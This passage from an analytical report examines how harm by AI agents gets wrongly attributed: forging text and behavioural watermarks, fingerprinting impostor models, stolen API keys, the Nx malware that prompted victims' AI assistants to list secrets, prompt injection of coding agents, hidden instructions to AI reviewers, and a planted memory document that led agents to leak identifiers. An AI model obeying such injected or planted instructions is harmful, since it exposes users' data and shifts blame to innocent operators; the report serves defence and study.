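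Newer methods did better in the same comparisons. DITTO exploits the fact that a model trained on watermarked text tends to pick up the watermark. An and colleagues used it to imitate two of Meta's Llama models on book reports and creative writing. With the detector set to a nominal false-positive rate of 1 per cent, 70 to 99 per cent of the forged texts passed as watermarked. In one setting, 99 per cent of the forgeries passed but only 79 per cent of the genuine watermarked texts did. A stricter threshold would not have fixed this, because it would also have excluded more of the genuine texts. The forgeries didn't become consistently less fluent as the forged signal got stronger, so poor writing would not reliably have identified them.

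An and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that DITTO has a "universal ability" to imitate watermarks. They also tested it on SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark that picks tokens through a keyed tournament among candidates. On creative writing, 84 to 89 per cent of the forgeries passed, but on book reports only 6 to 13 per cent did, about the same rate as for ordinary unmarked text. When the forger's model came from a different family than the victim's, 43 to 55 per cent passed.

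The detector in these tests also had a nominal false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but it matched between 6 and 15 per cent of the texts that the unmarked models wrote. Some of the forgeries may therefore have passed by chance, though chance can't explain rates of 70 per cent or more.

Li and colleagues ran a smaller test of another method, De-Mark, against a green-and-red watermark on one Llama model. They made 100 forged texts in each of four settings. The detector identified 98 to 100 per cent of the forgeries as watermarked, but only 56 to 80 per cent of the genuine watermarked texts. It flagged none of the ordinary unmarked texts. However, many of the forgeries were of poor quality, and only 47 to 64 per cent both passed the detector and scored at least 3 out of 5 from an automatic quality grader. Each set of 100 took more than 11 hours of computing, not counting preparation.

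The version of De-Mark that Li and colleagues ran requires the victim model's token probabilities, which a vendor can withhold. Withholding them would not necessarily stop a forger, because An and colleagues tested a version that works without them, and 82 to 96 per cent of its forgeries passed.

All these experiments used models that the researchers could download and run. A vendor might limit or detect the queries to a live service, but none of the experiments measured how much that would hinder forgery. On present evidence, a match with a green-and-red watermark is weak proof of origin if anyone has a reason to forge it.

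### Changes to text that is genuinely marked

A forger may only need to edit a genuine message. Suppose a vendor's model writes a 200-token message with 140 green tokens, and the message includes the sentence "We will refund your deposit." Someone inserts the word "not" before "refund". If the green list depends only on the preceding token, the insertion can affect only the colours of the new word and the one after it. The count stays close to 140, so the detector still attributes the message to the vendor, even though the sentence about the refund now means the opposite.

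In what researchers call piggyback spoofing, an attacker edits a vendor's watermarked text to say something else, and the watermark still marks it as the vendor's. This works because designers want watermarks to survive editing, so that people can't evade attribution by changing a few words.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, dealt with this by putting two signals in the same text. The robust signal depends on the preceding token, so an edit damages it only locally. The fragile signal depends on everything written so far, so one early change disrupts it for the rest of the text. Their detector can then give three answers:

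- If it finds both signals, the text is intact.
- If it finds only the robust signal, someone has tampered with the text.
- If it doesn't find the robust signal, the text has no watermark.

They generated 500 texts for each combination of two models and two datasets, then replaced random tokens or reversed the sentiment of the text. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector flagged 89.5 to 100 per cent of the altered texts. The four single-signal watermarks they tested for comparison flagged at most 23.1 per cent. The second signal weakened attribution only slightly, since the detector still recognised at least 99.7 per cent of unaltered texts.

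The fragile signal is unaffected by changes that a reader can't see, such as swapping a Latin letter for an identical-looking Cyrillic one. Otherwise, harmless formatting differences could make an intact text look altered. Bileve, an earlier design that used a digital signature, had a similar problem. In tests by Feng and colleagues, it rejected 91.1 per cent of unaltered texts because the software split the delivered text into slightly different tokens from those the model had used.

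Some edits could still escape detection. A change in the last few words disrupts only the little text that comes after it. Feng and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

They also argue that their design would expose text forged from scratch. A forger could learn the robust signal about as easily as any other watermark of its kind, but the fragile one would be much harder to imitate, so the detector should report tampering. They did not test this. Even if they are right, a "tampered" result would only partly defend a framed vendor, because it implies that the vendor's model wrote an earlier version of the text, which is false if the whole text was forged.

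### Watermarks in an agent's actions

An agent may write very little that outsiders can examine and spend most of its time searching, clicking and calling tools. A behavioural watermark puts the signal in the agent's choice of actions. For example, when a customer complains about a late sofa, a furniture shop's agent might first look up the order or first ask for the delivery address. Either is reasonable, so the watermark can use a secret key to select which one to favour. Over many choices, the favoured options occur more often than they would by chance, and someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting them.

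A text watermark usually identifies a vendor, but a behavioural watermark can identify a particular operator. This helps an investigator decide whether the furniture shop or the marketing firm was responsible, but it also makes forgery more serious because a forged mark could directly implicate the shop.

Two of the designs from 2026 are AgentMark, by Huang and colleagues, and SeqWM, which shares some authors with DITTO. AgentMark samples the agent's choices so that, on average, the agent picks each action as often as it would without the watermark. SeqWM makes the favoured action depend on the actions just before it, which helps the mark survive if some steps are missing from the record. Both tie the mark to the exact names of actions, so renaming a tool can destroy it.

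Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, tried to fix this by marking groups of similar actions instead. They used a publicly available program to turn each tool's description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers. They then used these lists to sort 2,128 tools into 100 groups. The key determines which groups are green after which others. A renamed tool usually stays in its group. When they reworded the tools' names and descriptions, the detector still recognised 49 to 66 per cent of marked batches, each containing records from 20 sessions, compared with 5 to 17 per cent for a mark tied to exact names.

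The public program created a new weakness, because an outsider could use it to work out the same groups. In a forgery test, the attacker inferred from one marked record which groups were green and chose new actions from them, and every forgery passed.

Ji and colleagues therefore made the grouping secret as well. Their rule for an action *a* is

bin(*a*) = H(key, sign(R · E(*a*)))

Here E(*a*) is the list of numbers that describes the action, which can be pictured as a point in space. R is a set of secret cuts through that space, and "sign" records which side of each cut the point is on. H is a hash function that scrambles this information with the key to label the action green or red. Someone without the key can see that two actions are similar but can't tell whether they fall in the same group.

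The protection depends on the number of cuts. Eight cuts produce at most 2⁸, or 256, groups, so an attacker who has watched the agent for a while has seen most of the ones that matter. In the tests, 94 to 99 per cent of the attacker's new actions fell into a group that had already appeared. With 64 cuts, less than 1 per cent did. The overall success rate is a weighted average,

success = c × (success in groups already seen) + (1 − c) × (success in new groups)

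where c is the share of actions that fall into groups already seen. For a new group, Ji and colleagues proved that guessing the colour is no better than tossing a coin unless the attacker can guess the key. The proof treats the hash as a perfectly random function, which is a standard simplification.

The measurements support this. In the main set-up, the share of forgeries with new actions that passed fell from 100 per cent to about 21 per cent with eight cuts, and to 1.2 per cent with 64. That is no higher than the detector's false-positive rate, so the forgers had no advantage left. In the five other combinations of dataset and text-encoding program, 1.6 to 9.2 per cent of forgeries still passed with 64 cuts, although a longer run brought all six averages to 5.5 per cent or less. Using more than 64 cuts made no further difference.

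### Why a key does not stop copying

The secret key protects the operator only against a forger who has to mark new actions, because that forger must predict which actions will be green. Copying the victim's actions requires no prediction, because the victim's agent has already used the key to choose them.

Ji and colleagues built sequences from steps the victim had taken, arranged in orders the victim had also used, and 76 to 98 per cent passed the detector, depending on the model. The victim's genuine sequences passed 88 to 98 per cent of the time, so the detector could barely distinguish the copies from the originals. None passed when the copied steps were in random order, because the mark depends on each action together with the one before it.

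Partial copies passed less often. When three-quarters of a record came from the victim and the rest was unmarked behaviour, 44 per cent passed. When half came from the victim, 12 per cent passed. However, a forger may be able to try more than once. If each attempt has a 44 per cent chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three passes is 1 − 0.56³, or 82 per cent.

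Making the mark depend on two preceding actions instead of one helped only against a forger who ignored the change, whose success rate fell from 93 to 8 per cent. A forger who knew about the change and adapted to it succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Ji and colleagues report the problem as unsolved. They suggest searching the operator's logs for near-duplicates of a disputed record, which would help against repeated attempts.

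They also argue that a straightforward replay isn't really a forgery, because the victim's agent did perform the recorded actions and the watermark correctly identifies it. That is true, but an investigator needs to know whose agent caused a particular incident. If someone presents last month's record of the furniture shop's agent as a record of yesterday's harassment, the watermark will correctly identify the shop, and the investigator will still blame the wrong company.

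The figures for copying are best read as upper limits. The test counted every copied record that passed, including ones made entirely of the victim's own behaviour. Ji and colleagues also didn't check whether the assembled sequences would make sense as real sessions, and one that didn't might arouse suspicion. They used five fairly small models and only 30 batches for each, so a single batch changes a result by about three percentage points.

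### Marks that are good for one session

Besides guessing or copying, a forger could learn the victim's habits. If a behavioural watermark always favours the same choice in the same situation, someone who sees enough of the agent's records can work out which choices it favours without knowing the key. Web services, marketplaces and tool providers may hold such records.

Rahaman and colleagues designed a watermark called AgentAnchor to prevent this. Every session has its own public identifier, which could come from the marketplace where the session starts. At each step, the agent derives a temporary key from the operator's secret, the session identifier and the general type of situation over the last three steps. It uses HMAC, a standard function whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the secret. When a customer complains about a late sofa, the shop's agent might slightly favour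 looking up the order in one session and asking for the address in the next, so what an observer learned from the first session is useless in the second.

To test this, Rahaman and colleagues had a simulated attacker study 200 marked records of an agent playing ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and then alter 50 unmarked records to make them look marked. They repeated the experiment with four ways of deriving the key and kept everything else the same. For each record, the verifier first checked for the mark of an operator named in advance ("detection"). It then checked whether the record pointed to exactly one of 256 possible operators ("attribution").

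| What the temporary key depended on | Forgeries that passed detection (of 50) | Forgeries attributed to the operator (of 50) | Genuine records detected (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step number and recent actions, as in AgentMark | 17 | 8 | 48 |
| Preceding actions, as in SeqWM | 9 | 4 | 47 |
| Type of situation only | 41 | 21 | 45 |
| Type of situation and a fresh session identifier | 1 | 0 | 44 |

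The one forgery that got past the session identifier was probably a coincidence. The verifier accepts about one in 1,000 unmarked records by chance, and it made 672 decisions about forgeries across the tests with fresh identifiers, so the expected number of false detections was 0.67. The design still failed the researchers' criterion, set in advance, of zero successful forgeries.

The first two rows of the table test only the way AgentMark and SeqWM derive keys. The complete systems use other methods to embed and detect the mark, so these rows don't measure how easily someone could forge a mark from either system. Rahaman and colleagues also ran this comparison after their main evaluation. The attacker was unusually well informed because it had seen marked records of the same tasks it was forging, so a typical attacker might do worse.

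AgentAnchor's protection depends most on session identifiers being fresh and genuine. When the attacker had already seen records with the same identifiers, 44 of the 50 forgeries passed detection, and the verifier attributed 25 to the operator. AgentAnchor also assumes that the verifier can trust the probabilities the agent recorded for its possible actions, and that the attacker can't learn from the verifier's answers.

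The secret must not leak, and everyone who holds it must be honest, because anyone who can check the marks can also make them for any of the 256 operators. If a vendor checked marks for all its customers, a dishonest employee with the secret could frame any of them.

AgentAnchor doesn't prevent replay either. A copied record would carry its original session identifier, but an investigator could tell that it came from another session only with a reliable list of which identifiers belonged to which sessions. Signed logs are one way to provide that list.

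A guilty operator can easily evade detection by removing the session identifier from records. When Rahaman and colleagues did this, the verifier detected none of the altered records. Session binding therefore defends against framing but not evasion, and an unmarked record is not evidence that an operator is innocent.

Damage to a record can occasionally implicate an uninvolved operator. The researchers altered genuine records in dozens of ways, such as rewording the observations or deleting steps, and the verifier named the wrong operator in 8 of 2,970 decisions. It made no such mistakes with intact records, but it often couldn't name anyone from a single record, so an investigator with one abusive session might get no answer. Working from single records, it identified the right operator for 42 of 50 in the household game and only 13 of 30 on a simulated shopping site. With five records at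 a time, it was right in every case.

### What fingerprints can identify

A fingerprint needs no cooperation from the operator or the vendor, because it consists of habits the model already has. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) fingerprints agents by how they make and correct mistakes. It gives the agent awkward strings of characters to copy exactly into a tool. Models divide text into tokens differently, so they tend to fail on different strings. They also react differently when the tool reports an error. For example, the smaller of two Llama models often shortened the text and failed again, while the larger one more often corrected the formatting.

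Zhao and colleagues tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told the other five to claim to be GPT-4o and hide their real identities. AgentTrace identified the right model 96.0 per cent of the time with 50 of these strings, and 92.8 per cent with ten. The sequence of corrections mattered most for closely related models. Without it, the method could only guess between two models from the same family.

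A conventional comparison of writing style did much worse, with an accuracy of 29.6 per cent. It recognised GPT-4o in 94 per cent of cases, but the published scores imply that about two-thirds of the outputs it attributed to GPT-4o came from impostors. Instructing a model to pose as another was therefore enough to get the other model blamed. AgentTrace almost never made this mistake.

That result covers only an easy form of imitation. Accuracy stayed high when Zhao and colleagues changed the models' instructions and made their choices more random, but they didn't test a model that deliberately copies GPT-4o's way of correcting errors. They acknowledge that software between the model and the tool could hide some of the errors by tidying the model's output, and that an agent that stops after its first failure would leave little evidence.

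A website can collect fingerprints without asking the agent to do anything. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and timing of agents browsing Wikipedia and Amazon, and used these to identify which of 14 models was behind each agent. The highest score for any model was 96 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and wrong identifications. The average across four sets of tasks was about 75 per cent, against about 7 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy rose slowly, from 27 per cent after ten recorded events to 56 per cent after 50.

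Most of the fingerprint was in the timing, so adding random delays between actions made the classifier much less accurate. So did telling every agent to follow the same browsing procedure. Both effects largely disappeared once Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained the classifier on agents with these changes. These defences hide which model is running rather than imitate a chosen one, so the results don't show how hard imitation would be.

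Errors without any attacker are easier to demonstrate. A classifier trained to identify 14 models may be applied to a fifteenth. When Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data, the classifier could usually recognise it as unfamiliar, but not reliably. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, but when it was left out, the classifier did worse than chance at recognising it as unknown on three of the four sets of tasks. In a real investigation, a listed model could be blamed for the behaviour of one missing from the list.

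The fingerprint also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the browser. When a classifier was trained with one harness and the same models used another, its accuracy was close to chance. Training on both harnesses brought accuracy back to 74 to 81 per cent, but an investigator rarely knows which harness a harmful agent used, and operators can write their own.

Even a perfect fingerprint, like a text watermark, would identify the model but not the account using it. It could not distinguish the furniture shop from the marketing firm, because both use the same model.

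## What if the innocent account really did run the harmful agent?

An attacker who can use or steer someone else's AI account doesn't need to forge a marker. The harmful calls appear in the vendor's log under the victim's account because they went through it, and a canary or watermark would correctly point to that account. Since 2024 this has happened in three ways: criminals have used stolen customer keys, malware has prompted AI tools on victims' computers, and AI systems have followed instructions hidden in content they read. The attackers in the known cases wanted access, data or a favourable answer. None seems to have tried to frame the victims, but an investigator could have blamed them anyway.

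### Stolen keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to make prohibited images with Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the customer. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group had stolen the keys from several companies and built a service that let other people use them. The users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

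Each image came with a genuine content credential, a label that names Azure OpenAI as the source, though the group's software could remove it. An investigator who started from a labelled image could have identified the vendor, found the matching request in Microsoft's log and traced it to a company that had merely lost its key.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four of them, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and calls the group Storm-2139. It doesn't say whether Microsoft suspended any of the customers before discovering the thefts.

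The lawsuit also prompted suspected members of the group to send Microsoft's lawyers several emails blaming other members. These accusations may have been accurate, but the senders had an obvious reason to shift blame away from themselves.

### Malware that used its victims' AI tools

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of programming tools installed about 6 million times a week. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity* that the attackers had stolen the token the Nx team used to publish releases, and that the malicious versions stayed online for four hours.

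The malware collected passwords and keys from developers' computers. It also looked for three AI assistants, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and told any it found to list files that might contain secrets. It then posted what it had gathered to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. The assistant's vendor would have seen a suspicious request from a real customer's computer, under that customer's normal login.

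Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed. About half the victims in its sample had at least one of the AI tools installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default restrictions blocked almost a quarter of those it received. The AI tools helped steal data in fewer than a quarter of cases.

GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, found AI tools on only 33 per cent of the systems it examined. The malware targeted these tools on 366 systems, and on 95 of those (26 per cent) they produced the list of files. The two companies analysed different samples, which may explain why their figures for installed tools differ.

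A refusal protected the victim's files, but it may have made the victim's account look more suspicious, since a vendor's abuse team might well review refused requests. Neither company reports that a vendor suspended a victim's account.

The Nx attack also made the first kind of abuse possible. Wiz found fewer than 100 working keys and passwords in the 20,000 files it saw, but most were for AI services and cloud platforms. A thief could have used some of them to run an agent on the victim's account. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* discusses Nx and three other cases from 2025 in which malicious code carried prompts for AI models, including PromptLock, the New York University prototype.

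### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An attacker may not need the victim's key or computer. In a prompt injection, someone slips instructions into the material an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers found such weaknesses that year in coding tools from Cursor, GitHub and Google.

OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a demonstration by researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN. While working with a repository that contained no obviously malicious code, Claude Code ran commands that gave outsiders access to the developer's computer. The OECD entry refers to "direct harm to developers", but eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* makes clear that this was a proof of concept.

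People have used hidden instructions outside the laboratory too. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites a Nikkei investigation that found researchers from 14 universities had put hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to be positive. A reviewer who relied on an AI tool could have submitted a biased report without knowing about the instructions. Datadog says that hackerbot-claw, the account that described itself as a Claude agent, was also designed to target projects' AI-powered workflows.

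Checking the model's output could clear the furniture shop after a stray canary match, but not if the shop's agent had obeyed a hidden instruction to harass the customer. A reviewer would then find the abusive messages in the log, which would seem to confirm the shop's guilt.

### The Misattribution Gap

The cause of an agent's behaviour may have entered its memory long before the harm. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone plants a single document in the shared memory of a company's agents. They call it a "Misattribution Gap" when investigators blame the model for something the document caused.

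The test system had three agents that wrote reports together using a shared store of 90 genuine documents. The planted document read like company policy, but it led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the rules prohibited. The store didn't record where a document came from, so the agents treated an outsider's upload as trusted guidance in every later session.

Ahad and colleagues tried 70 such documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. With the main model, 65 of them increased prohibited outputs. In the other five, the agents included the identifiers even without the planted document. The average increase across those 65 documents was 69 percentage points for the main model and 51 to 64 points for four others. In a longer test with 14 of the most effective documents, the damage reached its full extent within five sessions and had not faded after 20.

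The paper's abstract says that four safety classifiers detected nothing across 510 checkpoints. The detailed results support this for only two of them, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, and give the total as 508. The other two, which were general-purpose tools, raised some alarms. LlamaGuard flagged 20 per cent of the final reports. WildGuard flagged 30 per cent of the reports and 14 per cent of the documents at upload. Still, 54 of the 70 documents caused no alarm from any classifier at any stage.

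The evidence that the documents would also have fooled people is less clear. Three annotators rated most of the candidates for plausibility and "concern", and Ahad and colleagues kept those with low concern scores. But on the scale printed in the paper, a low score means the annotator was highly concerned, so either the scale or the selection rule must be wrong.

Ahad and colleagues gave 64 of the harmful cases to three automated methods for explaining agent failures. The correct answer was always the planted document. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third returned "memory ambiguous" every time. The abstract's claim that "the attribution system" blamed the model in all 64 cases is therefore true of only one of the three methods. Ahad and colleagues argue that a company would retrain the model even after an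 ambiguous result, but they didn't test this.

They also offer a proof that nobody can distinguish a poisoned memory from a misbehaving model by auditing the model alone. The result doesn't extend to an auditor who reads the documents the agents retrieved. In 59 of the 65 effective cases, the main model's written reasoning cited the planted document as its authority, so a person who read that reasoning would have known which document to check.

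The study concerns a mistake that happens earlier than blaming the wrong customer but has similar consequences. An outsider who saw only the reports would conclude that the company's own agents were breaking privacy rules, and would overlook the person who uploaded the document. None of the methods was choosing between accounts, so the study doesn't measure how often investigators would blame the wrong customer.

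### Finding the document that caused the harm

To find the real cause, Ahad and colleagues remove documents and see whether the harm stops. Their test works as follows:

1. Run the agents three times to confirm that they usually produce the prohibited output.
2. Rank the documents in memory by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the top document and run the agents three more times. If the harm stops, that document is the cause. Otherwise, put it back and remove the next one.

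The test identified the planted document in 21 of 25 attacks. Ahad and colleagues exclude one attack in which the harm didn't recur, so they report a success rate of 87.5 per cent (21 of 24). In the three remaining failures, one model kept producing patient identifiers after the document was gone, because it had picked up the pattern from the medical vocabulary in earlier reports.

The test raised no false alarms, but it was tried on only 14 harmless cases. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 10 per cent, the test would have a 23 per cent chance of raising none (0.9¹⁴). The result also comes from the last of six runs, and Ahad and colleagues changed the procedure and replaced a troublesome document between runs. Two of the earlier runs had one false alarm each.

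Removing one document at a time doesn't reveal the cause if two documents would each cause the harm alone, because when one is removed, the other still causes it. Testing every combination would solve this in principle, but a store of 91 documents has 2⁹¹ combinations, or about 2.5 × 10²⁷. The test also requires a working copy of the agents and their memory, which a vendor normally doesn't have.

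AttnTrace needs only the text that the model received and the output under suspicion. When a language model writes a word, it gives each earlier word an attention weight based on how much it draws on that word. AttnTrace scores each passage by averaging only its highest weights, because most words in even an influential passage matter little. It repeats the calculation on random selections of passages, since two passages that push the model towards the same answer would otherwise share the attention and both look less important.

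On one set of questions, 95 per cent of the passages that AttnTrace identified were malicious, and it found 95 per cent of the malicious passages. An earlier method, TracLLM, scored 80 per cent on both measures. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per case, compared with more than 100 for TracLLM. Wang and colleagues also report that it withstood an attack designed to defeat it. If investigators can't run the original model, they can use an open one instead.

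A vendor could apply AttnTrace to a session in its log, but the method assumes that some passage caused the bad output and looks for the most likely one. If the marketing firm had itself ordered the harassment, AttnTrace could still rank the other passages the agent had read, and one of them would come first. So a reviewer would have to read that passage and judge whether it told the agent to harass anyone.

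### Telling the owner from an intruder

Login and network records can help clear an account's owner when an intruder connects from somewhere the owner doesn't. After the Nx attack, the thieves used stolen GitHub tokens through the Tor anonymity network, and their script sent requests labelled as coming from a Python program. An owner who had never used either could cite the records as evidence of an intruder. But an unfamiliar address doesn't prove the owner innocent, because owners also use anonymity services and rent new servers.

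These records would not have cleared the developers whose AI tools the Nx malware used, since the requests came from their own computers. Comparing requests across accounts might have cleared them. The malicious versions of the main Nx package contained only three wordings of the prompt, so a vendor could have found the same requests in many unrelated accounts within about a day. Shared malware would explain this much better than hundreds of customers independently writing the same prompt.

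For hidden instructions and planted documents, the most useful record is of where each piece of text came from. Ahad and colleagues labelled every document from outside the company, and the label was still there in a later session in all 110 of their tests. An earlier system lost its label in 101 of them. But the label doesn't show who uploaded the document, and it can disappear if an agent summarises the document, because the summary then counts as the company's own work.

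| How the account came to cause harm | What the vendor's log shows | What could help clear the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the key | Harmful requests sent with a valid key | Unfamiliar connections, or the key in a known leak |
| Malware used the owner's AI tool | Harmful requests from the owner's computer | The malware itself, or identical requests in many accounts |
| The agent obeyed hidden instructions | The owner's agent producing the harmful output | The instructions, and a record of who supplied them |

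### Stopping the harm and blaming the owner

A vendor may have to stop a harmful session before anyone knows who is at fault, because delay can do great harm. In the Nx case, almost 90 per cent of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the repositories that exposed them. Thieves used stolen tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. GitHub then cancelled most of the tokens, which protected the owners without accusing them of anything.

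The right way to stop the harm depends on its cause. If someone stole the customer's key, replacing it shuts out the thief and lets the customer carry on working, whereas closing the account also locks out the customer. If someone planted a document, replacing the key or ending the session would leave it in place, and the agents would read it again next time.

People disagree more about whether the owner also deserves a penalty. Microsoft's customer agreement makes the customer "responsible for any use" that breaks its terms. One practical argument for this rule is that the customer controls the key and decides what the agent may read, while the vendor can't see most of the customer's system. Another is that if vendors excused everyone who claimed to have been hacked, guilty customers would claim it too. But the clause is about users whose access the customer controls, so it is debatable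 whether it covers someone who stole the key. In the lawsuit, Microsoft treated the companies whose keys were stolen as victims.

According to the complaint, Microsoft normally emails a customer about confirmed abuse and gives them a chance to explain or fix it, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. A thief who makes thousands of prohibited images is likely to trigger that exception, so an innocent customer could lose the chance to explain when they need it most. Even a customer who gets the chance may have nothing useful to say at first. When Wiz warned more than 50 major organisations about the Nx attack, the vast majority said they had not known they were affected.

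Chocron and colleagues count harm from a hijacked agent as unintentional, but they leave open whether the operator is responsible for it. That seems to depend on how much care the operator took. Microsoft advises customers to check code for keys before publishing it and to replace keys regularly, so leaving a key in public code is careless, but losing a well-protected key in a break-in may not be. Microsoft's announcement says Storm-2139 collected keys from public sources, but according to the complaint, nobody knows exactly how the group got all of them, so outsiders can't judge how careful these customers were.

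Most of the developers in the Nx case had only installed an update to a popular tool. The Nx team bore more responsibility, and Strumpflohner acknowledges a "critical mistake" that let anyone who gained access to the project's repository publish a release. The company in Ahad and colleagues' scenario was less responsible than the Nx team but more so than the developers. It could hardly have known that two specialised classifiers would miss the planted document, but it could have kept a record of who uploaded what.

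## Can signed records keep the innocent from being framed?

A digital signature can stop people who don't hold a company's key from forging records in its name, but it can't show that a record is true or that the company is to blame for what its agent did. The watermarks described above don't even prevent forgery by whoever checks them. In the 1990s, publishers wanted to trace pirated copies to the customers who had leaked them. Cryptographers working on this met the same problem and made protection against framing a formal requirement.

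### What cryptographers mean by framing

In 1995, Dan Boneh and James Shaw studied how publishers can hide a different code in each customer's copy of a file. Customers who compare their copies can find and change only the positions where their codes differ. By doing so, they could assemble another customer's code, and that customer would get the blame.

Boneh and Shaw called a code *c*-frameproof if no group of up to *c* customers can do this. Let Γ be the set of all the customers' codes, W the codes held by the group, and F(W) everything the group can produce by changing the positions where its copies differ. The condition is

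F(W) ∩ Γ = W for every group W of at most *c* customers

In other words, the group can't produce any customer's code except those of its own members. Suppose three customers have the codes 100, 010 and 001. The first two can see that their copies differ in the first two positions, so they could produce 000 or 110. But both have a 0 in the third position, so they can't find that position or produce 001.

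A frameproof code protects the third customer but may not expose the other two, because 110 is not any customer's code. Boneh and Shaw proved that if two of at least three customers may be working together, no code can always identify a guilty one with certainty, so any tracing scheme has to allow a small chance of error.

Frameproof codes protect buyers from one another but not from the seller, who knows every code. A dishonest employee of the seller could leak a buyer's copy and blame the buyer, and a guilty buyer could claim this had happened. In 1996, Birgit Pfitzmann and Matthias Schunter proposed asymmetric fingerprinting to deal with both problems. The buyer chooses a secret and signs a commitment to it, which fixes the secret without revealing it. The two sides then create a copy containing the secret through a protocol that never shows the seller the secret or the finished copy.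 If the copy later turns up on a pirate site, the seller can extract the secret and show it to a judge along with the signed commitment. The seller can't fabricate this proof, because it can learn the secret only by finding the buyer's copy. Formally, an honest judge must never find an honest buyer guilty, even if the seller cheats. However, a buyer whose copy is stolen and leaked would still look guilty.

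Mihir Bellare, Haixia Shi and Chong Zhang gave a stricter definition in 2005 for group signatures, which let any member sign on the group's behalf without revealing to outsiders which member signed. An official called the opener can identify the signer and must provide a proof that anyone can check. Their condition, non-frameability, requires that an attacker have only a negligible chance of producing a signature and an acceptable proof that an honest member signed something they didn't. This must hold even if the attacker controls the opener, the official who admits new members, and every other member. Their guarantee that the opener can trace every signature is weaker because it requires the official who admits members to be honest. If that official is corrupt, a signer might escape identification, but honest members are still protected from being framed.

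If checking a mark requires a shared secret, anyone who can check it can also forge it. AgentAnchor, the session-bound watermark, has this weakness. Public-key signatures avoid it because the signer keeps a private key, and everyone else checks signatures with a public key that can't create them.

A vendor's ordinary log doesn't protect customers from being framed by someone at the vendor. An API key is effectively a shared secret, because the customer sends it to the vendor with every request. If the log shows a harmful request under a furniture shop's account, the evidence that the shop sent it is the vendor's word. The vendor has little reason to lie, but if a dishonest employee made up the entry, the shop couldn't use the log to prove it.

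### Signed agent identity

Under Web Bot Auth, the draft standard by Meunier and Major, agents sign their web requests using public-key cryptography. The website checks each signature against a key published at a web address the agent gives. The draft forbids shared secrets because they "break non-repudiation", meaning the sender could plausibly deny having made a request.

A website must confirm that the key is published at that address before attributing a request to it. Rijo (2026), who covers online advertising for PPC Land, notes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that a website that skipped this step could attribute a request to a domain it had never contacted.

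A valid signature may cover only part of a request. It must cover the domain of the website receiving the request, but covering the specific page is optional. It covers the text of a message only if the agent adds a digest, a short code calculated from the text. If the harassed customer receives an abusive message through a form on her website, a valid signature may prove that the shop's key signed a request to her site without proving that the request contained the abusive text.

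An attacker can also replay a signature until it expires. Rijo says the recommended maximum is 24 hours, but Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused signatures. An attacker can use a stolen key for longer because the draft has no way to cancel one immediately. The owner can only remove the key from the published list and wait for websites to refresh their copies of the list, which they may keep for a day in the draft's example.

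Meunier and Major point out that most web requests are unsigned, so a website learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature. If the shop normally signs its requests, an unsigned abusive request is at most weak evidence that someone else sent it, because the shop could have left the signature off.

Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard, although companies already use it. It is built on HTTP Message Signatures, a signing method published as a specification in February 2024. Cloudflare proposed the agent version in May 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, approved a working group that October. The group originally planned to submit a specification for approval in April 2026, but it did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft until 1 September.

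Most of the adoption details below come from Rijo's explainer. The Meta entry comes from Rijo's *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026), which reports findings by the security company DataDome.

| Company | What it does with signatures |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Checks them across its network |
| OpenAI | Signs requests from ChatGPT's agent |
| Google | Signs some requests as an experiment, and advises websites to keep relying mainly on address checks |
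| Amazon | Signs browser traffic from its Bedrock AgentCore service with a key for the whole service, and plans separate keys for customers |
| Visa and Mastercard | Worked with Cloudflare on agent payment schemes that use the same method |
| Meta | Began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026, though few carry a signature so far |

The signature usually identifies the company that provides the agent, not the customer using it. If the marketing firm and the furniture shop both used Amazon's service, their agents' requests would carry the same identity. The working group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes end-user authentication. It also excludes traffic between agents, so the standard wouldn't directly help when one company's agent misleads another's.

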